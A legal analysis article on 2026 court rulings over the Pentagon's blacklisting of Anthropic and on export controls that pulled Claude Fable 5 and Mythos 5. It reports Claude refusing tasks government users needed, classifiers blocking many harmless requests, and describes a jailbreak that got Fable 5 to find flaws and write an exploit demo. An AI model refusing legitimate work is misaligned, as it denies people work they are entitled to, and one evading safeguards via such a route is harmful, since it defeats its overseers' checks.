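The main question was whether "otherwise manipulate" requires a bad motive. Anthropic argued that the words end a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code, so Congress must have meant hostile acts of the same kind. Lawyers often read general phrases at the end of lists this way. The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. In its view, a supplier who trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating the product's design to control what it does. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on what the company does. Katsas wrote that such manipulation was a "certainty" in Anthropic's case, not just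 a risk, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

The wording supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and the word would be unnecessary if every item required malice. "Extract data" doesn't imply a particular motive either.

This reading is hard to limit, because every software company decides what its product will and will not do. As the majority understands "manipulate," the designer of a payroll program that blocks duplicate payments has manipulated its function. The definition would then cover almost every software company, and the main limits on the power would be the Secretary's own findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work.

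*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had itself described the threats it wanted to address. That criticism is fair if the statute's words are ambiguous. A judge who finds them clear would normally apply them as written, even if Congress was thinking of foreign spies.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped government users from getting work done. There had also been a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

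*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, and that Anthropic had already fixed the earlier refusals. The judges still upheld the designation, considering it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

The Pentagon feared that AI models might fail in an emergency. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The developer's good faith would not protect soldiers who depend on a system that shuts down. Claude's training on general principles makes this fear more plausible. The model may apply a principle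 such as respect for privacy to a case nobody foresaw, including a lawful intelligence task that nobody trained it to refuse.

Still, this would be a reason to test the model thoroughly or buy a different one. Banning the model from contractors' work also depends on the second finding, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, which Anthropic challenged unsuccessfully.

Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had violated the statute's procedures. Normally, a supplier receives notice of a proposed exclusion and a chance to respond before the decision. Hegseth used the urgent procedure, which let him decide before hearing from the company. The 180-day removal period seems at odds with his claim of urgency, though the Pentagon could argue that a slow removal needed to begin immediately. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under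 the statute or the Constitution, and rejected the due process and free speech claims.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, disagreed with her colleagues about what Section 4713 means. She argued that Congress had not given the government power to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

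She had signalled this view at the hearing in May. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. She added that the department had failed to support its claims.

Her reading limits Section 4713 to dangers like those its neighbouring words describe, and it prevents companies from being excluded over features they openly sell. It also fits with the other remedies available, because a buyer who dislikes a disclosed restriction can buy elsewhere, while nobody can bargain over a hidden defect. After the hearing, the Notice & Comment blog made the related point that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security statute.

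The majority's best answer to Henderson is that Congress changed the wording. In 2018 it already had the older definition, which used "adversary" and "subvert", but it wrote "any person" and "manipulate" instead. Courts usually assume that such changes are meaningful. Replacing "adversary" clearly widens the group of suppliers that officials can exclude, because a careless or greedy American company may not be an adversary. It is less clear that Congress replaced "subvert" in order to cover honest conduct.

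### Three suppliers

Three other hypothetical companies sell to the Pentagon. A radio maker hides code in its equipment so that it can copy soldiers' messages. A drone company sells an autopilot that will not fly near civilian airports, and states this on the first page of the manual. A satellite company sells photographs, but refuses to sign a clause that would let the military use them for any lawful purpose.

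The radio maker is the easy case. Katsas and Henderson would exclude it under Section 4713, whose definition expressly covers extracting data. Lin would probably do so under Section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts. The only doubt arises if the company wanted the messages for a non-hostile purpose such as market research, because its lawyers could argue that it was not an "adversary". That argument would fail under Section 4713, because "any person" can create the risk.

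The judges would disagree about the drone company. Lin would find neither an adversary nor subversion. Henderson would see a restriction that the company announces in advance and enforces honestly. Under the majority's reasoning, the company would meet the definition, however sensible its reasons, because it deliberately designed its product to prevent something the customer may want. The Pentagon would still have to find that no less intrusive measure would work. That finding should be hard to make when the Pentagon can ask for an autopilot without the restriction or buy another drone, though it had similar choices with Claude.

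An autopilot is more predictable than a language model, which favours the Pentagon. A pilot can look up the distance at which the drone will turn back. Anthropic can publish the principles it teaches Claude, but it cannot list every request Claude will refuse. Henderson's phrase "honest and upfront" therefore describes the company's behaviour better than the customer's experience, because an officer might know the policy and still not foresee a refusal that matters.

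The satellite company should be safe from exclusion on every reading. Its photographs are the same whether or not it signs the clause, so it manipulates nothing. But if it sold software that it updated every month, the majority's reasoning might allow its exclusion. The definition covers the risk that a supplier *may* manipulate a product, and anyone who writes a product's updates can manipulate it. The Pentagon could argue that a company that refuses a contract term might enforce its refusal in the next update, and many software suppliers are in that position.

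Anthropic resembles both the drone company and the satellite company. Like the drone company, it has trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. But its dispute with the Pentagon was over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Lin found that the limits on those uses existed only in the contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the D.C. Circuit judges themselves had written in April that the "impetus" for the designation was Anthropic's refusal. To treat a contract dispute as a risk of product manipulation, the majority had to accept the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would train the disputed limits into Claude. That is the weakest part of the ruling, because Anthropic had held the same limits since it began supplying Claude Gov, and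 the government identified no version in which it had secretly trained them in. The majority didn't require proof that it had, since the statute is about risk.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The courts were interpreting definitions in different statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because Section 3252 refers to an adversary and Section 4713 does not. Someone could accept both rulings and conclude that Anthropic is not a saboteur but does manipulate its own product. Henderson and Katsas disagree far more directly than Lin and Katsas do, because they read the same sentence and reached opposite results.

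The courts' rulings are harder to reconcile on whether a milder measure would have worked. Both statutes require, in almost the same words, a finding that none would, and Hegseth made that finding under both on the same day about the same company. Lin held that he had only recited it, while the D.C. Circuit let it stand. The different wording of the statutes' definitions cannot explain this, but each court reviewed its own record, and the D.C. Circuit seems to have given more weight to Hegseth's judgment about military risk.

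The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising the government, while the D.C. Circuit attributed his decision to the company's refusal to accept the contract term.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but it cannot stop them from dealing with Anthropic in the rest of their business. The civilian agencies covered by Lin's ruling cannot carry out Trump's order. These outcomes may not be permanent, since Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Defence contractors can take little reassurance from the California ruling because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, the government "only had to win once" to create risks for the businesses that rely on Claude.

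## Punishment for speech, false reasons and fair procedure

The D.C. Circuit reads Section 4713 to let the Pentagon exclude almost any company that decides what its own software will do. An official still may not use that power to punish a critic, give a false reason for using it, or withhold the fair procedure the Constitution guarantees. Anthropic raised these objections to what Hegseth did between 27 February and 3 March. It won on all three in California and on none in Washington.

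### What counts as retaliation

A city may close a restaurant because its kitchen is dirty, but not because the owner criticised the mayor. Cases are harder when both are true, because courts then have to decide what caused the closure.

Judge Lin used the test that binds federal courts in the western states. The company must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the official's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response. If it does, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have. For example, a city that closed a critic's restaurant over a dirty kitchen would have a weak defence if its inspectors had ignored the kitchen for years.

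The government told Judge Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", only a contract. She rejected this in her August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei had explained Anthropic's limits to Hegseth in person and then to the public, and people can speak about matters of public importance while negotiating a contract, as the Supreme Court said in 2018 about unions bargaining over public employees' pay. Dorf on Law had argued that the refusal to sell was not speech, but Lin did not need to treat it as speech, because Anthropic had also explained the refusal in public.

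The government did not dispute that its measures could deter people from speaking, so the only remaining question was motive. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures discouraged "professional debate" about the technology. Trade associations said their members feared the same treatment.

Lin found the motive first in the wording of the posts. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men wrote that it had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But Trump wrote in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted to force the department to "obey their Terms of Service". That sounds more like a complaint about the contract, so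 the posts support either reading.

Michael's memorandum of 2 March is better evidence. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and that during the talks its risk level had risen from a "potentially manageable" negotiation to an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons. Anthropic had insisted on its terms, claimed an approval role in operations, used the talks for public relations while growing hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin concluded that the publicity was the principal reason, which probably overstates it, since Michael listed the contract terms first. But he described the dispute as potentially manageable at first, which suggests that he would not have considered Anthropic a threat because of the terms alone. The test requires only that speech was a substantial factor.

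### Would the Pentagon have acted anyway?

The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything publicly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered no consequences until it refused. It also said that a department trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after the speech.

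Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for top-secret work. Nobody at the department had recorded any distrust before the dispute reached the press. The government's only example of lost trust from the negotiations was an email in which Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

She also relied on a claim by the government's lawyers that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She reasoned that if this was the danger, signing the clause on 27 February would not have prevented the punishment, so the refusal to sign could not explain it. This argument is less persuasive, because Hegseth had offered the clause as the way out and would hardly have excluded a company that had just accepted it. The lawyers' claim shows instead that their sabotage theory fits the events badly.

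The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between them. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. According to Katsas, the Pentagon took no action against Anthropic in 2024 or 2025, kept negotiating in January 2026 after Amodei published his essay, and acted only when the talks broke down. He wrote that rhetoric like that in Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging executive action, and that the post was mostly about access to Claude "for every lawful purpose". Judge Henderson did not reach the question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

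Katsas and Lin disagree partly about who has to prove what. As Katsas stated the test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required proof that speech was a substantial factor, and then looked to the government to show that it wasn't the deciding one. If an official probably acted both because of a company's speech and for another reason, the company can win under Lin's test and lose under Katsas's.

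The order of events doesn't show whether the government acted because Anthropic refused the clause or because it criticised the demand. Amodei did both in one published statement on 26 February, and the government acted the next day. The Pentagon's best evidence that it was responding to the refusal is a meeting two days before the statement, when Hegseth privately threatened to exclude Anthropic unless it signed, but didn't ask it to stop talking. Lin replied that newspapers were already covering the dispute by then.

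Anthropic's best evidence of retaliation is how far the measures went. A refused Pentagon contract explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the federal housing agency did, or why a defence contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under Section 4713, which covers work for the department, and the majority's explanation is plausible for that exclusion. Lin was reviewing the wider measures as well. The two courts conflict over the Section 3252 designation, which also concerned defence work and which Lin held to be retaliation. The Michael memorandum matters most on that designation, and Katsas doesn't discuss its complaints about the press in the passage that Reason reproduces.

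### The looser test for contractors

Governments have more freedom to act against the speech of people who work for them. The rule comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), about an Illinois teacher dismissed for a letter to a newspaper criticising how the school board raised and spent money. The teacher won, but the Supreme Court held that judges must weigh an employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services. In 1996 the Court extended this approach to contractors, in the case of a rubbish collector who had criticised his county's commissioners.

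The Pentagon wanted Lin to apply *Pickering*, under which strong "legitimate administrative interests" can outweigh the speaker's rights. She refused because the government had gone beyond acting as a customer. Its lawyer had conceded in court that measures other than keeping or ending a contract fall outside *Pickering*, and that she should judge all the measures together. Since one measure banned private dealings with Anthropic, the test did not apply to any of them. Lin added that the government had made a public example of Anthropic to influence other companies, and trying to change how a whole industry behaves is regulation.

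Lin thought Anthropic would also win under *Pickering*. The government said that a company doesn't turn a private contract dispute into a matter of public concern by making it public. Lin replied that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which plainly concerns the public. The government had only a hypothetical risk of sabotage to weigh against that speech, and it had responded with a permanent ban across agencies that have nothing to do with defence.

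The government relied on a recent ruling by the appeals court above Lin's, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). That court had let stand an order restricting federal unions even though talking points issued with it contained hostile remarks about the unions. The order itself contained no such remarks and had a legitimate security basis, and the judges thought the President would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put the insults in the orders themselves.

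If the Pentagon had ended its own contract and done nothing else, *Pickering* would have applied and the case would have been much closer. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The 1996 decision comes close to establishing that it would.

### False reasons

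A company claiming retaliation has to show what motivated the official, but a company claiming pretext can win by showing that the official's stated reason was not genuine, without proving the real one.

The leading example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution and the census statute allowed the question, and that Ross had enough evidence to choose it. But documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. By five votes to four, the Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department because Ross's explanation did not match the evidence of how he had decided.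 Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", but that a judge may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones.

Lin found a similar mismatch, starting with the dates. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael finished the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. Almost every supporting document dates from that Monday or Tuesday, or from the lawsuit. The exception is a vendor's preliminary report of 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

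The government replied that a Secretary may favour an outcome before his staff have studied it. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted an administration's second decision to end a border programme. Lin noted that the department in that case spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas Michael's justification came one business day after the announcement. Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months, so he hardly needed six weeks to learn about the contract dispute, but he did need longer to learn how Claude works on military systems, which he got wrong.

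The government's reasons also changed. Michael first feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation or let it "drift" by feeding it new data. The concern later became a poisoned update. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and they presented Michael's court declarations as a fuller account of his original reasoning. They also cited an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. But the press published that memo on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, and nothing suggests that he had seen it before signing.

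On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called Anthropic a hostile company. Lin treated the email as evidence of bad faith, though she said her conclusion did not depend on it. The government argued that the continuing talks proved the dispute was about contract terms. A buyer who objects to only one clause has good reason to keep negotiating, so the email supports the D.C. Circuit's view of why Hegseth acted. But Section 3252 required the Pentagon to believe that Anthropic might sabotage its systems, and officials don't normally offer a new contract to a company they suspect of that.

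Lin drew a similar inference from the government's interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced that it would supply Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, having already briefed senior officials. Ten days later Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it, and news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain this interest. It could have said that one office may want help finding software flaws while another wants the supplier kept out of weapons, or that officials had changed their minds by April. By then Lin's injunction had also stopped agencies from enforcing the ban, although it did not make anyone use the model. Even so, it would be odd for officials to ask a company to search for hidden flaws in government software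 if they thought it likely to plant them.

### Notice before or after the penalty

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a protected interest without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide what process is due. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a paper review, without first holding a hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake that a hearing would prevent, and the burden on the government of holding one. Eldridge lost because written medical evidence is fairly reliable and he could have a full hearing later.

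A company must first show that it lost something the amendment protects. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, damage to reputation counts only if the government also takes away a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this idea to a Wisconsin law that let officials post notices naming people who drank too much and forbidding anyone to sell them alcohol.

The most useful recent precedent was the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). In January 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai, a Shanghai maker of lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without warning. On 18 August 2026 three judges unanimously held that this violated due process. The label damaged Hesai's name, and the listing made it automatically ineligible for certain government contracts. Companies have a right to be considered for a contract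 "in common with all other persons", though not to win one. Unless the government shows a particular need for speed, it must warn the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply.

Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon did this (Clough, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*, 2026). The court cited "national security and foreign policy realities" for leaving it there, according to the company's statement in Global Times' *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD's 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). Instead of relying on stigma-plus, a company can argue that the label has shut it out of its trade, but that is hard to prove. The drone maker DJI lost its due process claim four days before Hesai won, because its lost business fell "well short" of being shut out, although it did win a fresh review of its listing (Tom's Hardware, *DJI scores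 a win in fight against US ban*).

Lin ruled nine days after *Hesai* and followed it closely. Hegseth had officially labelled Anthropic an adversary, and the company had lost its right to compete for federal work. The government said the label had done no real harm, since Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures by then.

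Lin then asked whether the Pentagon had urgent reasons to act before hearing from Anthropic. Courts accept this when, for instance, a suspected terrorist group would move its money as soon as it learned of a freeze. The Pentagon had no comparable reason. It tests every new Claude model and decides when to install it, so it could have refused updates while it waited for a reply. It also had no secrets to protect, because it later filed the entire record in public. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access in a single letter. The government argued that Anthropic could appeal within thirty days and could sue, but Lin held that later remedies are enough only when there is a strong reason for acting first.

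The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. According to The National Law Review, the court considered this enough because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly. The majority also doubted that the exclusion had stigmatized Anthropic, noting that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion afterwards. It thought the department would have hurt the company's reputation just as much by ending the contracts in the ordinary way and stating the same security concerns.

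The case probably differs from *Hesai* because Section 4713 contains an urgency provision and Hegseth had made a formal finding under it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the same three judges called the meaning of an urgent national security interest one of the case's "novel and difficult questions". If the finding alone is enough, a Secretary can avoid giving prior notice simply by making one. The result is easier to defend under *Mathews*, which requires asking what a hearing would have added. The D.C. Circuit was considering training restrictions that Anthropic admitted, whereas Lin was considering a sabotage claim that Anthropic could have refuted. Advance notice would therefore have corrected fewer mistakes in the D.C. Circuit case, although the company could still have argued for a milder measure.

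### How far judges should defer

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security because they know little about military operations and are not held responsible when a weapon fails. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active conflict. In a harder case in 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite his earlier statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security justification apart from those statements.

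Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, has since asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the institute cites the company's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. A government may take a developer's warnings seriously, but if courts accept them as grounds for excluding the developer, companies will have a reason to stop giving them.

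*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the usual authority for the limits of judicial deference on national security, though the government won the case. American groups wanted to teach peaceful methods, such as petitioning the United Nations, to Kurdish and Tamil organisations that the State Department had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law that made this a crime, deferring to the government's judgment that even peaceful help can free resources for violence. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and that the Court would not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

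Deference is strongest for predictions. Hegseth is better placed than any judge to say whether a refusal by Claude could endanger troops. Military expertise helps very little in determining why he acted, which is a question about the past that judges routinely answer from letters and testimony in ordinary employment cases. The government can fairly object that judges who search a Secretary's posts for bad motives may block measures the country needs. The burden-shifting test partly addresses that danger, since a measure survives if the government proves it would have taken the same step anyway.

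### The official who says nothing

Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises officials for making flimsy allegations against businesses and for abusing those businesses on social media. A cynical official might conclude that the allegations were acceptable and only the abuse was a mistake.

Suppose Hegseth had posted nothing. He sends Anthropic a letter saying that the Pentagon cannot rely on a model trained to refuse some tasks, and gives it thirty days to reply. The intelligence under secretary writes the risk assessment. Six weeks later, Hegseth excludes Claude from defence work under Section 4713. All the documents are about reliability, but Hegseth privately wants to punish Anthropic.

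He would almost certainly win. Anthropic's evidence would be the timing and Heck's account of the February meeting, which fit a contract dispute as well as they fit retaliation. The due process claim would fail because he had given notice. Under *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a judge could not reject a sound reason for the decision merely because there was also a bad one. If he had relied on Section 3252 instead, he would probably lose before Lin, because she read that statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic is open about the restrictions it trains into Claude.

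A lawsuit can still expose a hidden motive if officials have recorded it in internal files. Michael put his complaints about the press in an internal memorandum, which Anthropic saw only after it had sued. Courts usually judge an agency's decision on the agency's own file, but Lin could look beyond it on the constitutional claims, and the emails also came into evidence.

He also has to give up much of the punishment, because a quiet order based on Claude's reliability in defence systems could not plausibly cover the Treasury or a contractor's private business. During the thirty days, Anthropic would reply that it can't switch Claude off, and he would then have to defend the exclusion on the training restrictions alone.

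## Export controls used to withdraw a model

In a letter to Anthropic dated 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to two of the most capable AI models on the market. Officials had mostly used these controls for goods, technical data and computer chips. As a result, nobody, American or foreign, could use the models by that night. The letter contained no evidence, and it had none of the insults that had helped Anthropic win in Judge Lin's court.

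### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from doing hazardous cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still get nothing dangerous.

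On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

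Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

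Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The new letter also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

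Anthropic made commitments in exchange. Lutnick listed three in his letter of 30 June, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, but set no criteria for judging whether either had happened.

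In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that government testers can examine them and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The company was already doing some of this, but the dispute over one jailbreak ended with lasting arrangements for future models.

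### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only allowed routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

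Outside specialists mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

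David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Earlier worries that groups connected to China had access to Mythos reportedly also played a part (Gizmodo, *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*).

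Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have got by the same route. Officials had to judge that second risk on the Friday. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its classifiers, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the blocked abilities.

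The government's later conduct makes the alarm look excessive. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the same testing body.

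### The case for acting the same day

A model on general release can do harm quickly if its safeguards fail. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and Anthropic said the recall affected hundreds of millions of people. If a foreign intelligence service had learned the technique over the weekend, it could have used the model to attack unpatched systems. No agency could have written a rule in that time. Officials said they had asked first and Anthropic had refused. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a fix would have prevented the order.

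Lutnick also dropped the measure once Anthropic had dealt with the reported problem. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Congress had not passed one, so officials who thought the danger was real had to use existing laws.

The weakness of this case is that Lutnick restricted foreigners, and a jailbreak works for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter and left the flaw open to American criminals. The order worked as a recall only because the company could not tell which users were foreign. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them may have been needed to fix the flaw. The government can answer that foreign military hackers were the gravest threat and that export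 law was the only quick tool available. That may be right, but officials were still using export law to address a product safety problem.

### How the law reaches a company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter may need a licence because its product is on a published control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights of the most advanced AI models to that list, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

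A product that is not on the list may still need a licence because of its destination and what the buyer will do with it. The regulations restrict exports that support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended the controls to cover foreign military intelligence services, as Congress had instructed.

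Because exporters do not always know who their customers really are, BIS can privately notify a company, in an is-informed letter, that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk and now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. A public rule often follows.

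Lutnick's order also relied on the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Universities, chemical firms and research laboratories often need licences for this reason. The order therefore covered an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa as well as a customer in Toronto. The rule exempts permanent residents and certain protected people, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

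Officials could then control the model's weights or access to the hosted model. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them can run the model. But Fable 5's users never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A licence requirement for the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees and left Fable 5 online. To take it offline, the government needed to control access, and nobody had used export law for that before.

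Lutnick wrote of exporting and transferring "the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic might have argued that answering prompts neither exports nor transfers a model, and left the service running. But officials had already told the company to take the models down, and the penalties included prison, so it had little reason to test that argument.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under the regulations, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when the company passes it on in speech or writing (Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable 5 involves neither, because the user gets answers to questions without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

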